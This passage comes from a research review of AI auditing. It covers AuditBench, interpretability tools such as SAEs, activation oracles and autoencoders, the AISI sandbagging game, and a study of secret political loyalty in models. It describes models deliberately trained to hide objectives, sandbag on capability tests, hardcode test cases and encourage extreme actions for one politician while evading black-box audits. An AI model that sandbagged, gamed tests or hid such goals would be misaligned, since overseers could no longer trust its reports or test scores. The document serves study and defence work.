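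If this is right, the same tools should do better on ordinary tasks that call for the behaviour. An organism that builds loopholes into reward functions presumably has to represent something about a loophole while writing it. AuditBench did not test the agent with reports from such tasks, so its KTO results apply only to white-box tools used on the questions the organism was best prepared for.

### One organism that SAEs helped to expose

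The best case for SAEs in AuditBench is the organism from the first section that is sceptical of AI regulation. It is an SDF model with SFT adversarial training, and its scepticism appears when it discusses specific laws.

| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 1 |
| SAEs | 8 |
| Activation oracles | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 |

The SAE report showed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy until it noticed that the organism was biased against regulation of AI but not of other fields. Without such a lead, an agent has little reason to bring up AI legislation in ordinary chat.

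Fisher's exact test shows how likely such a difference would be by chance. There were nine successes in the 32 runs with plain chat or SAEs. If the SAE made no difference, any nine of the 32 runs were equally likely to be the successful ones. The probability that exactly $k$ of them were chat runs is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{16}{k}\binom{16}{9-k}}{\binom{32}{9}}.$$

This gives $P(1) \approx 0.0073$ and $P(0) \approx 0.0004$, so the probability of a result at least this favourable to the SAE is about 0.0077. Including equally lopsided results in favour of plain chat doubles this, giving a two-sided $p$-value of about 0.016.

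For a comparison chosen in advance, that would be fairly good evidence. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this organism out of 56 to illustrate a case where a tool made the difference. If SAEs had no effect on any of the 56, the chance that at least one would show such a large gain could be as high as

$$1 - (1 - 0.0077)^{56} \approx 35\%.$$

The true chance would be lower, because some organisms are so easy or so hard that two sets of 16 runs are unlikely to differ this much. But the example could also have come from any of four other white-box tools, which would raise the chance. A Bonferroni correction for 56 comparisons would require a $p$-value below 0.0009, which the SAE's gain does not reach. The activation oracles' gain, 14 successes against 1, has a $p$-value of about 0.000007, which is low enough even after correcting for all 672 pairings of a tool with an organism.

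The $p$-value also doesn't account for how the SAE helped. Features about AI governance are relevant to a bias against AI regulation, and the agent followed them up without knowing the answer, so it is more plausible that the SAE helped on this organism than that the agent was lucky. But the case can't show that the SAE would help on others. All 16 runs drew on features from the same 50 questions, so they provide much the same evidence about one model. The organism was also among the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used to tune the tool.

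Scaffolded prefilling's lead over the SAE has the same $p$-value, so this case is as much evidence that scaffolded prefilling beats SAEs as it is that SAEs beat plain chat.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Running the agent thousands of times is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with quicker tests that don't use the agent. In one, a language model reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a judge who knows the behaviour decides whether each piece of output would lead a blind auditor towards it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three causes.

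One problem is that agents don't use the tool enough. In two thirds of runs, agents given plain text completion never called it. On SDF behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed, agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs, although both versions give the same access to the organism. Agents also used prefilling badly, often starting the organism's answer with words it would probably have produced anyway.

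A noisy tool can also draw the agent away from an approach that would have worked. The agent identified the organisms that care strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with plain chat, but in 37 of 64 with the Petri transcripts. Petri's default instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read the summaries questioned the organism only about a third as often as agents without them. In half of the runs with Petri, agents used their questions to pursue ideas taken from it, such as self-preservation, which agents with plain chat almost never raised. Petri did help with the organisms that defer to users' mistakes, raising the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64.

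Honesty steering misled the agent more directly, because steered organisms often confessed to faults they didn't have. This is probably because of how Sheshadri and colleagues made the vector. They took the difference between two answers to a question about whether the model was designed to dismiss people's concerns, an "honest" one admitting that it was and a "dishonest" one denying any such goal. This vector could easily push a model towards confessing whether or not it has anything to confess.

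Even an agent with good evidence may not know what it means. One organism hardcodes test cases, which means it writes code that returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is very close to the planted behaviour. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, when they needed to give the organism an impossible problem and inspect its solution. Agents also misinterpreted black-box evidence. Petri's summaries explicitly described one organism's escalating enthusiasm, but agents reported it as sycophancy.

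The gap matters for studies that examine a tool's output without running an audit, such as the analyses of the Llama organism's features. AuditBench suggests that an auditor often fails to turn a relevant feature into a correct guess, at least when the auditor is a small language model.

### Weak agents, poor tools or a weak method

Readers of the announcement disagreed about what the results implied for interpretability. One commenter on LessWrong considered them a meaningful setback for hopes of using interpretability in audits, because the organisms' adversarial training had targeted only black-box attacks, yet white-box tools still mostly failed to outperform black-box ones. Another agreed that the results counted against current methods, but thought researchers had explored too few of the possible white-box methods to dismiss them in general.

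AuditBench gives good evidence that tool design matters. Scaffolding raised the success rate of text completion from about 35% to 58% without giving the agent any new access. Testing only the unscaffolded version would have led to the conclusion that text completion was useless. Better design could likewise improve the results of the white-box tools.

The SAE tool has limitations that a redesign could remove. It uses only the fixed questions, so the agent can't use it to follow up on something odd. It also discards most features before the agent sees them. A language model scores whether the features at each position form a coherent theme, and it is instructed to reject features about AI systems, model identity and model capabilities. Filtering these features is reasonable because most chatbot activations probably contain them. But several AuditBench behaviours concern AI, and the feature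 an auditor would most want to see on the Llama organism, one for reward models, might well be removed by a filter like this.

Shenoy and colleagues give a further reason to think the white-box scores were not an upper limit. Their introspection adapter reached 59% with the same kind of agent, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool in the earlier AuditBench figures. But the adapter changes the model's output instead of reading its activations, so its success doesn't show that a better SAE tool would do as well.

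Sheshadri and colleagues took care with the SAE and oracle tools, even if the design was poor. They filtered the tools' outputs in several ways and chose the settings on development organisms. They acknowledge that further work could improve all the tools, including the black-box ones. A fairer test would apply the SAE to the outputs of the scaffolded tool, so that the agent sees the same completions with or without the features active on them. The difference in success would show what activations add to questioning that is already good.

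The effect of the agent's weakness is harder to assess, since a stronger agent would also get more out of plain chat. It might write varied prompts without a helper, which would raise the black-box baseline and shrink the benefit of scaffolding. It might also have connected the competitive programming feature with hardcoded tests. It is unclear which effect would be larger, and Haiku 4.5 is now well behind the best models.

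In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger agent, Claude Opus 4.8, on a different task. The agent read a transcript containing an unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading parameter names, and judged whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The researchers checked the answer by making the change and running the model again. Some agents could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder up to five times, but none of them did better than an agent that only read the transcript. The result held for two target models and three families of agent, and after manual and automated attempts to improve how the agents used the tools.

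This suggests that white-box tools need more than a more capable agent. In the coding example, the autoencoder's description helped the agent see the cause. In other cases, the tools left out important information or were misleading, which cancelled out the gains.

This result is weaker evidence against the tools' value in blind audits, because the agent already had the behaviour and a proposed cause, and the tools mostly described things it could see in the transcript. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour may benefit just from learning which subject to ask about, as the agent did with AI regulation. Karvonen and colleagues chose these three tools because they had helped in earlier auditing games with fine-tuned models, and they still think the tools can be useful where no one can check the answer by rerunning the model. But they find the lack of any benefit on simple, checkable behaviours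 discouraging for harder ones.

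## Newer white-box tools tried on hidden behaviours

Honesty steering was the least successful tool in AuditBench. In April 2026 another group tried a different honesty vector and applied it more selectively. With these changes, the investigator agent found the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs on the SDF models, roughly as often as with the best black-box tool. Other researchers have built tools that describe activations in plain language. These have helped in some audits, but many of their descriptions are wrong.

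### Steering only some of the tokens

The group used malicious system prompts to get dishonest answers from Llama, then compared the model's activations on those answers with its activations on honest ones. To find an honesty direction, it fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that finds a direction separating the two sets and a boundary between them. The direction came from the ordinary Llama, not an organism, so an auditor could use it without knowing what an organism is hiding.

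Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. The group's two new methods first check where each token lies. Let $\hat v$ be the honesty direction, scaled to length 1, let $p = h \cdot \hat v$ be the honesty score of an activation $h$, and let $m$ be the boundary. If $p \ge m$, both methods leave the token alone. If $p < m$, they replace $h$ with

$$h + (s - p)\,\hat v \quad \text{(steering to a target)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad h + 2k(m - p)\,\hat v \quad \text{(mirroring)}.$$

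The target $s$ is the average score of honest answers plus a chosen number of standard deviations. With $k = 1$, mirroring moves a token as far above the boundary as it was below it.

Suppose the boundary is 2, the average honest score is 5, and the fixed vector adds 4 to every score.

| Score before steering | Fixed vector | Steering to the honest average | Mirroring, $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
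| 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| −2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

The fixed vector pushes the two honest tokens far beyond the normal range but barely gets the dishonest one to the boundary. The selective methods change only the dishonest token.

In practice, both methods moved tokens further than in this example. The settings that worked best for honesty were a target 36 standard deviations above the honest average and, for mirroring, $k = 4$, both the strongest the group tried. If the standard deviation in the example were 1, these settings would move the last token to 41 and 30 respectively. Many neutral tokens in Llama also fall below the honesty boundary, so steering to a target changed harmless text too. It lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 82.2% to 65.8%, while mirroring lowered it only to 78.9%. An auditor can tolerate some of this damage, because AuditBench's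 steering tool shows the normal answer beside the steered one.

The group attributes its success on AuditBench to both the selective methods and the new examples of honesty and dishonesty, but it did not report results there for a fixed vector made from the new examples, which would have separated the two causes. Its results on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, suggest that the examples mattered more. Llama was honest 53.6% of the time without steering. The new direction raised this to 77.1% when added as a fixed vector, 81.2% with steering to a target and 75.5% with mirroring. The choice of layer could also account for some of the difference between the original AuditBench tool, which steered at layer 40, and the new one, which steered at layer 26.

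### About level with the best black-box tool

| Tool added to chat | Where the score comes from | Success rate on SDF models |
|---|---|---|
| None | April 2026 retest | 42–44% |
| AuditBench's honesty steering | April 2026 retest, citing the original benchmark | 35–39% |
| Selective honesty steering | April 2026 retest | 83–91% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Sheshadri and colleagues | 86.6% after SFT, 82.6% after KTO |

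The new tool roughly doubles the success rate of plain chat, so $\Delta_{\text{chat}}$ is large. Its advantage over the best black-box tool, $\Delta_{\text{best}}$, is between −4 and +8 percentage points, depending on which of its scores belongs to which group of models. If each score came from 224 runs, as in AuditBench, the difference between two scores near 86% would have a standard error of about 3.3 points. These results are good evidence that a white-box tool can match scaffolded questioning on these models, but not good evidence that it can do better.

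Even the claim of parity depends on comparing scores from different experiments. In the retest's appendix on AuditBench, the group does not say whether it used the benchmark's investigator (Claude Haiku 4.5) or its judge. A stronger investigator or a more lenient judge could explain part of the gain, especially if the group also took the scores for plain chat from the original benchmark.

The versions of the benchmark probably differ too. In the revised AuditBench, honesty steering scored about 29% on SDF models with SFT, well below the 35–39% that the retest cites. The group therefore seems to have used the original release, which contained the faulty KTO models, so the comparison is more reliable for the SFT models. A conclusive comparison would need to test the same agent with each tool on the corrected models.

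The group reported no results for TD models, for which a better tool would be most useful because scaffolded text completion did no better than plain chat. Honesty steering might not help with these models either. It may make a model less likely to withhold information, but TD models rarely confessed even before adversarial training, so they may have much less to disclose.

Steering is also an unusual success for interpretability because, although it needs access to the model's internals, the agent still gets its evidence by reading what the model writes. The result supports giving auditors a model's weights, but it provides little evidence about whether they can learn a secret by reading activations.

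### How activation oracles work

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. To use one, an auditor runs the suspect model on some text and saves the activations from one or more tokens. The auditor then writes a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question, such as what goal the model is pursuing. At each placeholder, the software adds the saved activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at an early layer:

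$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

This scaling gives $v$ the same length as $h$ without changing its direction. For example, if $h$ is (3, 4), with length 5, and $v$ is (0, 20), then $v$ becomes (0, 5). Adding it to $h$ gives (3, 9), and the oracle continues with that. The scaling lets the same oracle read activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without adjustment.

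The oracle starts as a copy of the original model and learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a chat model's system prompt, such as what tone it sets;
- yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive;
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

The last kind needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as much of it as they like. Training the oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on one H200, a high-end AI chip. Karvonen and colleagues released their code and trained models, so others can use the tool without training it themselves.

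The oracle was not trained on fine-tuned models, but it can reveal some of what a model has learned from fine-tuning. In one test, 20 versions of a small Google model, Gemma 2 9B, each hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, where Llama followed hidden instructions encoded in its prompt, the oracle's lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three secret-keeping tests.

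An auditor in these tests already knew what kind of secret to ask about. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each test and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts. Their fourth test was closer to a blind audit, because an agent had to work out how six models had been fine-tuned, for instance on risky financial advice. The oracle received the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same prompt, with a general request to describe the text. The agent usually identified the subject of the training and did slightly better than with black-box methods. It also usually identified the subject when it used an earlier model-diffing tool. It generally did not recognise that the models were misaligned, although most of them behaved normally outside the subject of their training.

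In AuditBench, activation oracles were among the best white-box tools but well behind scaffolded questioning. The two sets of results are compatible, because an oracle may answer a good question well but be of limited use to an agent that can't come up with one.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two models together. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$, and the reconstructor reads only $z$ and tries to rebuild $h$. Writing $R(z)$ for the rebuilt activation, both models learn to reduce the error

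$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

Both models first train on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be focusing on at the end of a passage, because without this stage the verbalizer would produce nonsense. The rebuilt activations then account for about 30–40% of the variance in the originals, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%. The unexplained variance could still contain what an auditor needs, because the training rewards overall reconstruction accuracy and gives no special weight to goals or secrets.

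NLAs are also slow, so an auditor has to choose which tokens to describe. Each description is about 500 tokens long, and describing every token of a 300-token answer would mean generating about 150,000.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first checked whether the NLA could reveal the Claude organism's objective at all. They used nine prompts, including a question about the model's hidden goal and a request for a three-ingredient omelette. As the NLA's training progressed, its descriptions generally mentioned reward-model sycophancy more often. Some named the invented Oxford study, although the NLA's training text did not include the documents about it. In the later rerun of the game on this organism, the NLA helped agents in two of three conditions, while the SAE did not reliably help in any.

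The NLA started as a copy of the organism, so its output may not come entirely from the activations. An activation that represented only chocolate in an omelette might have been enough to make the verbalizer write about reward-model biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out the organism's latent knowledge. That is as much like questioning the organism in a format it never learned to resist as it is like inspecting its internals.

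An NLA that started from the original Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two explanations. If it also produced descriptions of reward-model bias from the organism's activations, the information would have to be in those activations. Activation oracles avoid this problem because they start from the original model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained NLAs for several popular open models, which can be tried on Neuronpedia. These NLAs were trained on the original models, so they have not learned any organism's secret. The researchers say that NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully. Starting a new NLA from the organism would replicate the Anthropic experiment more closely, but it would take considerable compute. For Gemma 3 27B, which is less than half the size of Llama 3.3 70B, the reinforcement learning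 alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. In the small AuditBench test from May 2026, an NLA's success fell to zero after KTO, which is a further reason not to assume that the result on Claude will carry over to open models.

### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

SAE features are hard to interpret, but an auditor can see that they need interpreting, whereas an oracle or an NLA gives clear answers even when they are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrongly and are not trained to express uncertainty. If an oracle names the secret word 21% of the time, an auditor who doesn't know the word can't tell from the answers alone which ones are right.

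An oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the text around an activation, in which case the auditor could have just read the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that this possibility makes oracles hard to evaluate, and identifies problems with the system-prompt questions and the token-prediction task used to train them. Its partial remedies include better conversations, text written by the model under study, and activations from several layers at once.

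Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning models on biographies of 100 invented people. They gave each model only a sentence stating a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. The sentence did not contain the answer, so reconstructing the text could not help. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained version, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles were therefore using some information beyond the text. But the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles failed to recover most of what the models had learned.

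The wording of a question can influence the answer too. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings changed the scores by about 10% in either direction. They argue that an unprompted description is better evidence, because a question about AI regulation, for example, already suggests what to say. They trained their oracles on a single narrow set of questions, so oracles with more varied training may be less sensitive to wording.

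NLA descriptions also contain fabricated claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by checking the descriptions' claims about the model's input text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For example, the description for a passage on Korean historical records included a specific chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

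The two models could also be using the descriptions as a private code, in which the ordinary meaning of the words is irrelevant. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which is good evidence against this. The researchers also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into steering vectors. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and the model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. So at least some of the descriptions contain information that affects what the model does.

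An auditor mostly needs to check claims about what a model believes or wants, which the text can't confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues approached this indirectly with a different belief, Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested. They looked at 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation if any description mentioned a test. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and it stayed the same or fell when they made the prompts more realistic. They conclude that the measure can show whether suspicion is higher in one setting than another, but not how strong it is.

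The same kind of comparison would help in a blind audit, where a topic that appears often in an NLA's descriptions can look like a discovery even if it appears almost as often for the original model. If AI regulation appears in 40% of the descriptions of an organism's activations and 35% of the descriptions of the original Llama's activations on the same text, a description that mentions it is only about 1.1 times as likely to come from the organism as from the original.

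## Sandbagging and secret loyalty: two behaviours black-box audits missed

The best tools in AuditBench used only what a model wrote. Auditors who relied on such tools did badly on two other sets of models, one trained to underperform on capability tests and one trained to secretly favour a politician. Both sets come mainly from outside Anthropic, although Sam Marks advised on the first and Fabien Roger co-wrote the study of the second. Auditors tried white-box tools only on the first set, with mixed results.

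### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test. Developers and governments use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags on a hacking test could reach the public with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran with the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team of two people from each organisation built five models. A blue team of five people from AISI had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

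The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a particular cue. The cue let the red team prove that the models still had the ability. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with the cue than without it. Cedar underperformed on many tests, but Oak did so only on a hacking test. The other three models were benign, but the red team gave two of them harmless oddities to mislead the auditors. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, padded with layers that do nothing.

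The blue team had the models' weights, test scores and transcripts, and could change any input. It could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew to be benign, but not with the other four models or with the model the red team had started from. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to every benign model, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

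| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on the hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its first report recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The team's stated probabilities are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules rewarded confidence. Guessing by coin flip would get at most one model right 19% of the time and at most two right half the time, so the totals are weak evidence about the methods, and the reasons for each mistake are more informative.

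### Why the black-box methods failed

Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. The team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Yew's transcripts seemed much more suspicious, although Yew computes the same outputs as the model the team trusted. The team expected Yew to be more capable because of its size, so ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, looked deliberate. An automated transcript reader also flagged Baobab's 49.9% score on a science test as a possible attempt to look neither weak nor strong.

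The team also tried sixteen system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Oak gained 8 points on the hacking test, which correctly made the team suspicious. Cedar gained less than some benign models, and the team never found a principled way to tell suspicious gains from innocent ones.

Having the model write the user's messages, which had revealed the Claude organism's objective, did not help either. Taylor and Bloom, in *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a commentary on the game, suggest that the sandbaggers may not think of themselves as sandbagging. Training a model to imitate a weaker one may make it underperform by reflex, without knowing why. If so, these models had no hidden knowledge to reveal, and we can learn little from the failure about models that sandbag knowingly.

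Black-box methods had done better in a trial game with easier models. In 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and became moderately suspicious of the other, with no false positives among three unmodified models. The sandbagger it caught had been trained on answers from a model told to make mistakes, and some of its errors were obviously intentional. The final game was harder because the red team had improved the imitation and added decoys.

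Some black-box methods that the team did not try work well on simpler cases. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies a statistical theory from educational testing. In its simplest form, the theory gives a model of ability $\theta$ this chance of answering a question of difficulty $b$ correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

One check looks for answers that do not fit any single level of ability, such as failures on easy questions alongside successes on hard ones. A second compares a model's ability with its own past results. Models told to sandbag on everything fell by a median of 1.69 on the ability scale, enough to lower an 80% chance of a correct answer to 42%. Together, the two checks caught 94–97% of sandbagging runs.

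Cedar would probably be harder to catch this way, because a good imitation of a real weak model should produce a believable pattern of answers, and the blue team had no earlier honest results for comparison. The game shows that several black-box methods failed, but it doesn't show that all of them would.

### What the probes detected

The white-box tool in the game was a linear probe. Like selective honesty steering, it uses a direction that separates honest from dishonest activations, but it only scores tokens and does not change them. The blue team found the direction by having each model play honest and dishonest characters, then averaged the scores over each answer. A higher score suggests deception. Models differ in their normal scores, so the team judged test answers against ordinary chat, roughly as follows:

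$$s = \text{average score on the test} - \text{median score on ordinary chat}.$$

Cedar's scores were high on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. After the game, the researchers used the cue to unlock Cedar and found that its scores were lower when it wasn't sandbagging, even after controlling for whether its answers were correct. This is the game's best evidence for interpretability, because the black-box methods had found nothing wrong with Cedar.

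The team nevertheless gave the probes little weight, for understandable reasons. Double negatives raised the scores of both Baobab and Oak, which the team noticed but could not correct for. Maple's scores were also high, but only because the sample of ordinary chat was too small and narrow. The probes did not work at all on Oak. The team discovered this during the game when it told Oak to sandbag and Oak's score did not rise, so it knew to ignore the probes there.

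Subtracting a baseline also makes a model harder to detect if it scores high on ordinary chat. A model that scores 5 on tests and 1 on ordinary chat stands out by 4 points. If it scored 4 on ordinary chat, it would stand out by only 1 point, even though its behaviour on the tests was the same.

Cooney and colleagues had similar trouble with calibration when they studied the type of probe the blue team had used. The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues traced part of that high detection rate to an apparent mistake in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the rate to 73.2%.

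With a threshold set on ordinary chat, the same probe barely beat guessing on their own organisms, one of which underperforms on maths questions in English. Its median AUROC there was still 0.75, meaning a randomly chosen lie would score higher than a randomly chosen honest answer about three times in four. The activations contained useful information, but an auditor who didn't already know which answers were lies would have had trouble using it.

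After the game, Taylor and colleagues also tried Goodfire's SAE on Cedar and Oak. Some of the most active features had labels related to errors, hedging and refusal, which might have aroused suspicion. But on the same tests, the top feature in the original Llama concerned refusing unethical requests, even though the model had not refused anything, so a blind auditor could easily have accused the original too. The researchers disagreed about how much the SAE would have helped, and Taylor and Bloom describe this part of the work as fairly quick. The AI Security Institute's summary for a wider audience, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, lists SAEs among the tools that were useful for identifying sandbagging, which is more than the paper supports.

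The rules also favoured white-box tools. The red team could train its models to defeat the black-box methods it expected, but not to defeat probes. Taylor and colleagues set this rule to represent a developer that keeps its white-box tests out of training, which is a reasonable case to study. A developer that trained against the probes might have made Cedar evade them too.

### Training the models to do their best

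Once the blue team could train the models, it fine-tuned them on a single question from a test, with a correct answer written by a Claude model. A model that is hiding an ability should improve much more from this than one that lacks it. Cedar improved greatly on test after test, and the team became almost certain that it was sandbagging. The same method lowered the team's suspicion of Maple.

With Oak, the method led the team to drop a correct accusation of sandbagging. The team had run out of time to set up training on tests that involve software tools, including the hacking test, so it trained Oak on other tests and saw no improvement in hacking. After the game, the researchers found that one worked example of the hacking test raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The cue raised it by only 13, so the example apparently did more than reveal the ability Oak was hiding.

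Training on one example also improved benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, which helped keep it under suspicion, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. The same training restored both sandbaggers to their full ability on the tests where they had underperformed, so it works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A developer that only wants an accurate test score may not need to know whether the training removed sandbagging or improved a benign model.

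Fine-tuning was the blue team's most effective method, but it is not an interpretability tool. The auditor changes the model's weights and then checks a test score, without reading any activations. This requires permission to change the weights, which AISI points out that outside testers often lack. The game's results therefore support giving auditors more than chat access, but much of that evidence comes from fine-tuning.

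*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) takes a white-box approach to the same problem of recovering hidden abilities. It searches 48 organisms, built from three smaller models, for layers where an intervention restores performance. The researchers examined each organism both when it was sandbagging and when it was answering honestly, but a blind auditor who doesn't know the cue has no honest answers to learn from.

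### How the game differs from Anthropic's

Both this game and Anthropic's 2025 Claude game used human auditors who did not know the answer. Three of Anthropic's four teams succeeded. They had to come up with the right hypothesis about a single model that had a hidden objective, whereas AISI's team already had the hypothesis and had to decide which of five models it was true of.

Anthropic's teams had no benign models to accuse falsely, whereas three of the AISI team's four mistakes in the first phase were false accusations. An auditor who accused all five models would have got two right, as many as the blue team did at the end. A tool that finds suspicious signs in any model could therefore seem helpful in Anthropic's game but lead to more false accusations in AISI's.

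AISI had only one blue team, and that team used every method on the same models, so nobody can calculate how often auditors would succeed with and without probes. Others can now run more systematic tests, because Taylor and colleagues released the models from both games, their code and a selection of transcripts. FAR.AI also built an online demo where anyone can play the blue team. The released models' identities are public, so new auditors would have to avoid reading about them.

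### A loyalty with narrow conditions

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to serve the interests of one politician, called A. If a user has extreme views and wants to take drastic action that would benefit A, the model encourages the action. Otherwise, it behaves like an ordinary assistant. By contrast, AuditBench's organism that favours Russia can show its loyalty whenever it discusses policy, so an auditor is much more likely to notice that loyalty by chance.

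In new conversations that met all the conditions, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user was not extreme and at most 1% when the user supported a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tested how much an auditor would have to know to find the loyalty. They used five static techniques, meaning that the auditor writes the prompts in advance and does not adapt them. These were direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, continuing raw text, and letting the model write the user's messages. Each technique had ten prompts, and each prompt was sampled three times, so each model produced 150 completions at each level of auditor knowledge.

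| Level | What the auditor knows | Static detection rate for the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | They can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus what activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 3.3–6.0% |
| 5 | All of the above | 4.7–16.7% |

None of the 1,350 completions at the first three levels revealed the loyalty. Knowing what activates the loyalty did not help at level 3, because the model responds only when the right politician is involved. At level 4, direct questions worked best, succeeding 10% of the time on the smallest and largest models and 17% of the time on the middle one. Prefilling still never worked on any of these three models.

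A completion counted as a confession only if it named A, described the right kind of user and mentioned the encouragement of extreme action. This rule sensibly excluded invented confessions, which models often produce under pressure. But it also excluded partial clues that a persistent auditor might have followed up, such as a completion that named A and got the rest wrong. A score of 0% therefore means that no completion revealed the whole loyalty, though some may still have contained useful clues.

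Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, the automated auditor from AuditBench, which can adapt during a conversation. Petri never triggered the loyalty at the first three levels. At level 5, with full instructions, it triggered the loyalty in 40% of its 20 conversations with the smallest model, 50% with the middle one and 40% with the largest.

The original models, which had no planted loyalty, sometimes gave loyal-looking answers to the same extreme requests. The original 1.5B model did so in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for its trained version. With only 20 conversations each, that difference could be chance. Still, an auditor who saw one such answer would have no reason to think it came from the trained model. Small models may simply go along with what a user asks.

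A better test is to change the politician and keep everything else the same. In another set of static tests at level 5, the 7B model revealed the loyalty in 18% of 50 completions about A, and in 4–8% of completions about each of four other politicians. This comparison doesn't require the original model, but the auditor has to know what to vary. Checking 50 possible conditions for each of 200 politicians, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 200,000 conversations.

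The models' narrowness also makes the result less general. Even with full information, Petri triggered the loyalty less often than the researchers' own test conversations did. Auditors may have failed partly because the behaviour is fragile outside situations like those in the training data. A loyalty more useful to its creator might appear in more situations and so be easier to find.

Someone with the training data would have had an easier time. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples with ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples of 100 for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven top-rated conversations were harmful. When only about one in 32 was harmful, one of the three top-rated conversations was. These numbers are small, but one such conversation would be enough to start an investigation. A more careful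 attacker might be able to disguise the data.

### From black-box failure to white-box need

Lamerton and Roger tried no white-box tools. They suggest that such tools may work better, since probes have detected other models with hidden triggers, and encourage researchers to try them on these models. Their results cannot show whether interpretability would have helped. The advantage of a white-box tool over the best black-box one, $\Delta_{\text{best}}$, depends on two success rates, and a black-box test measures only one of them:

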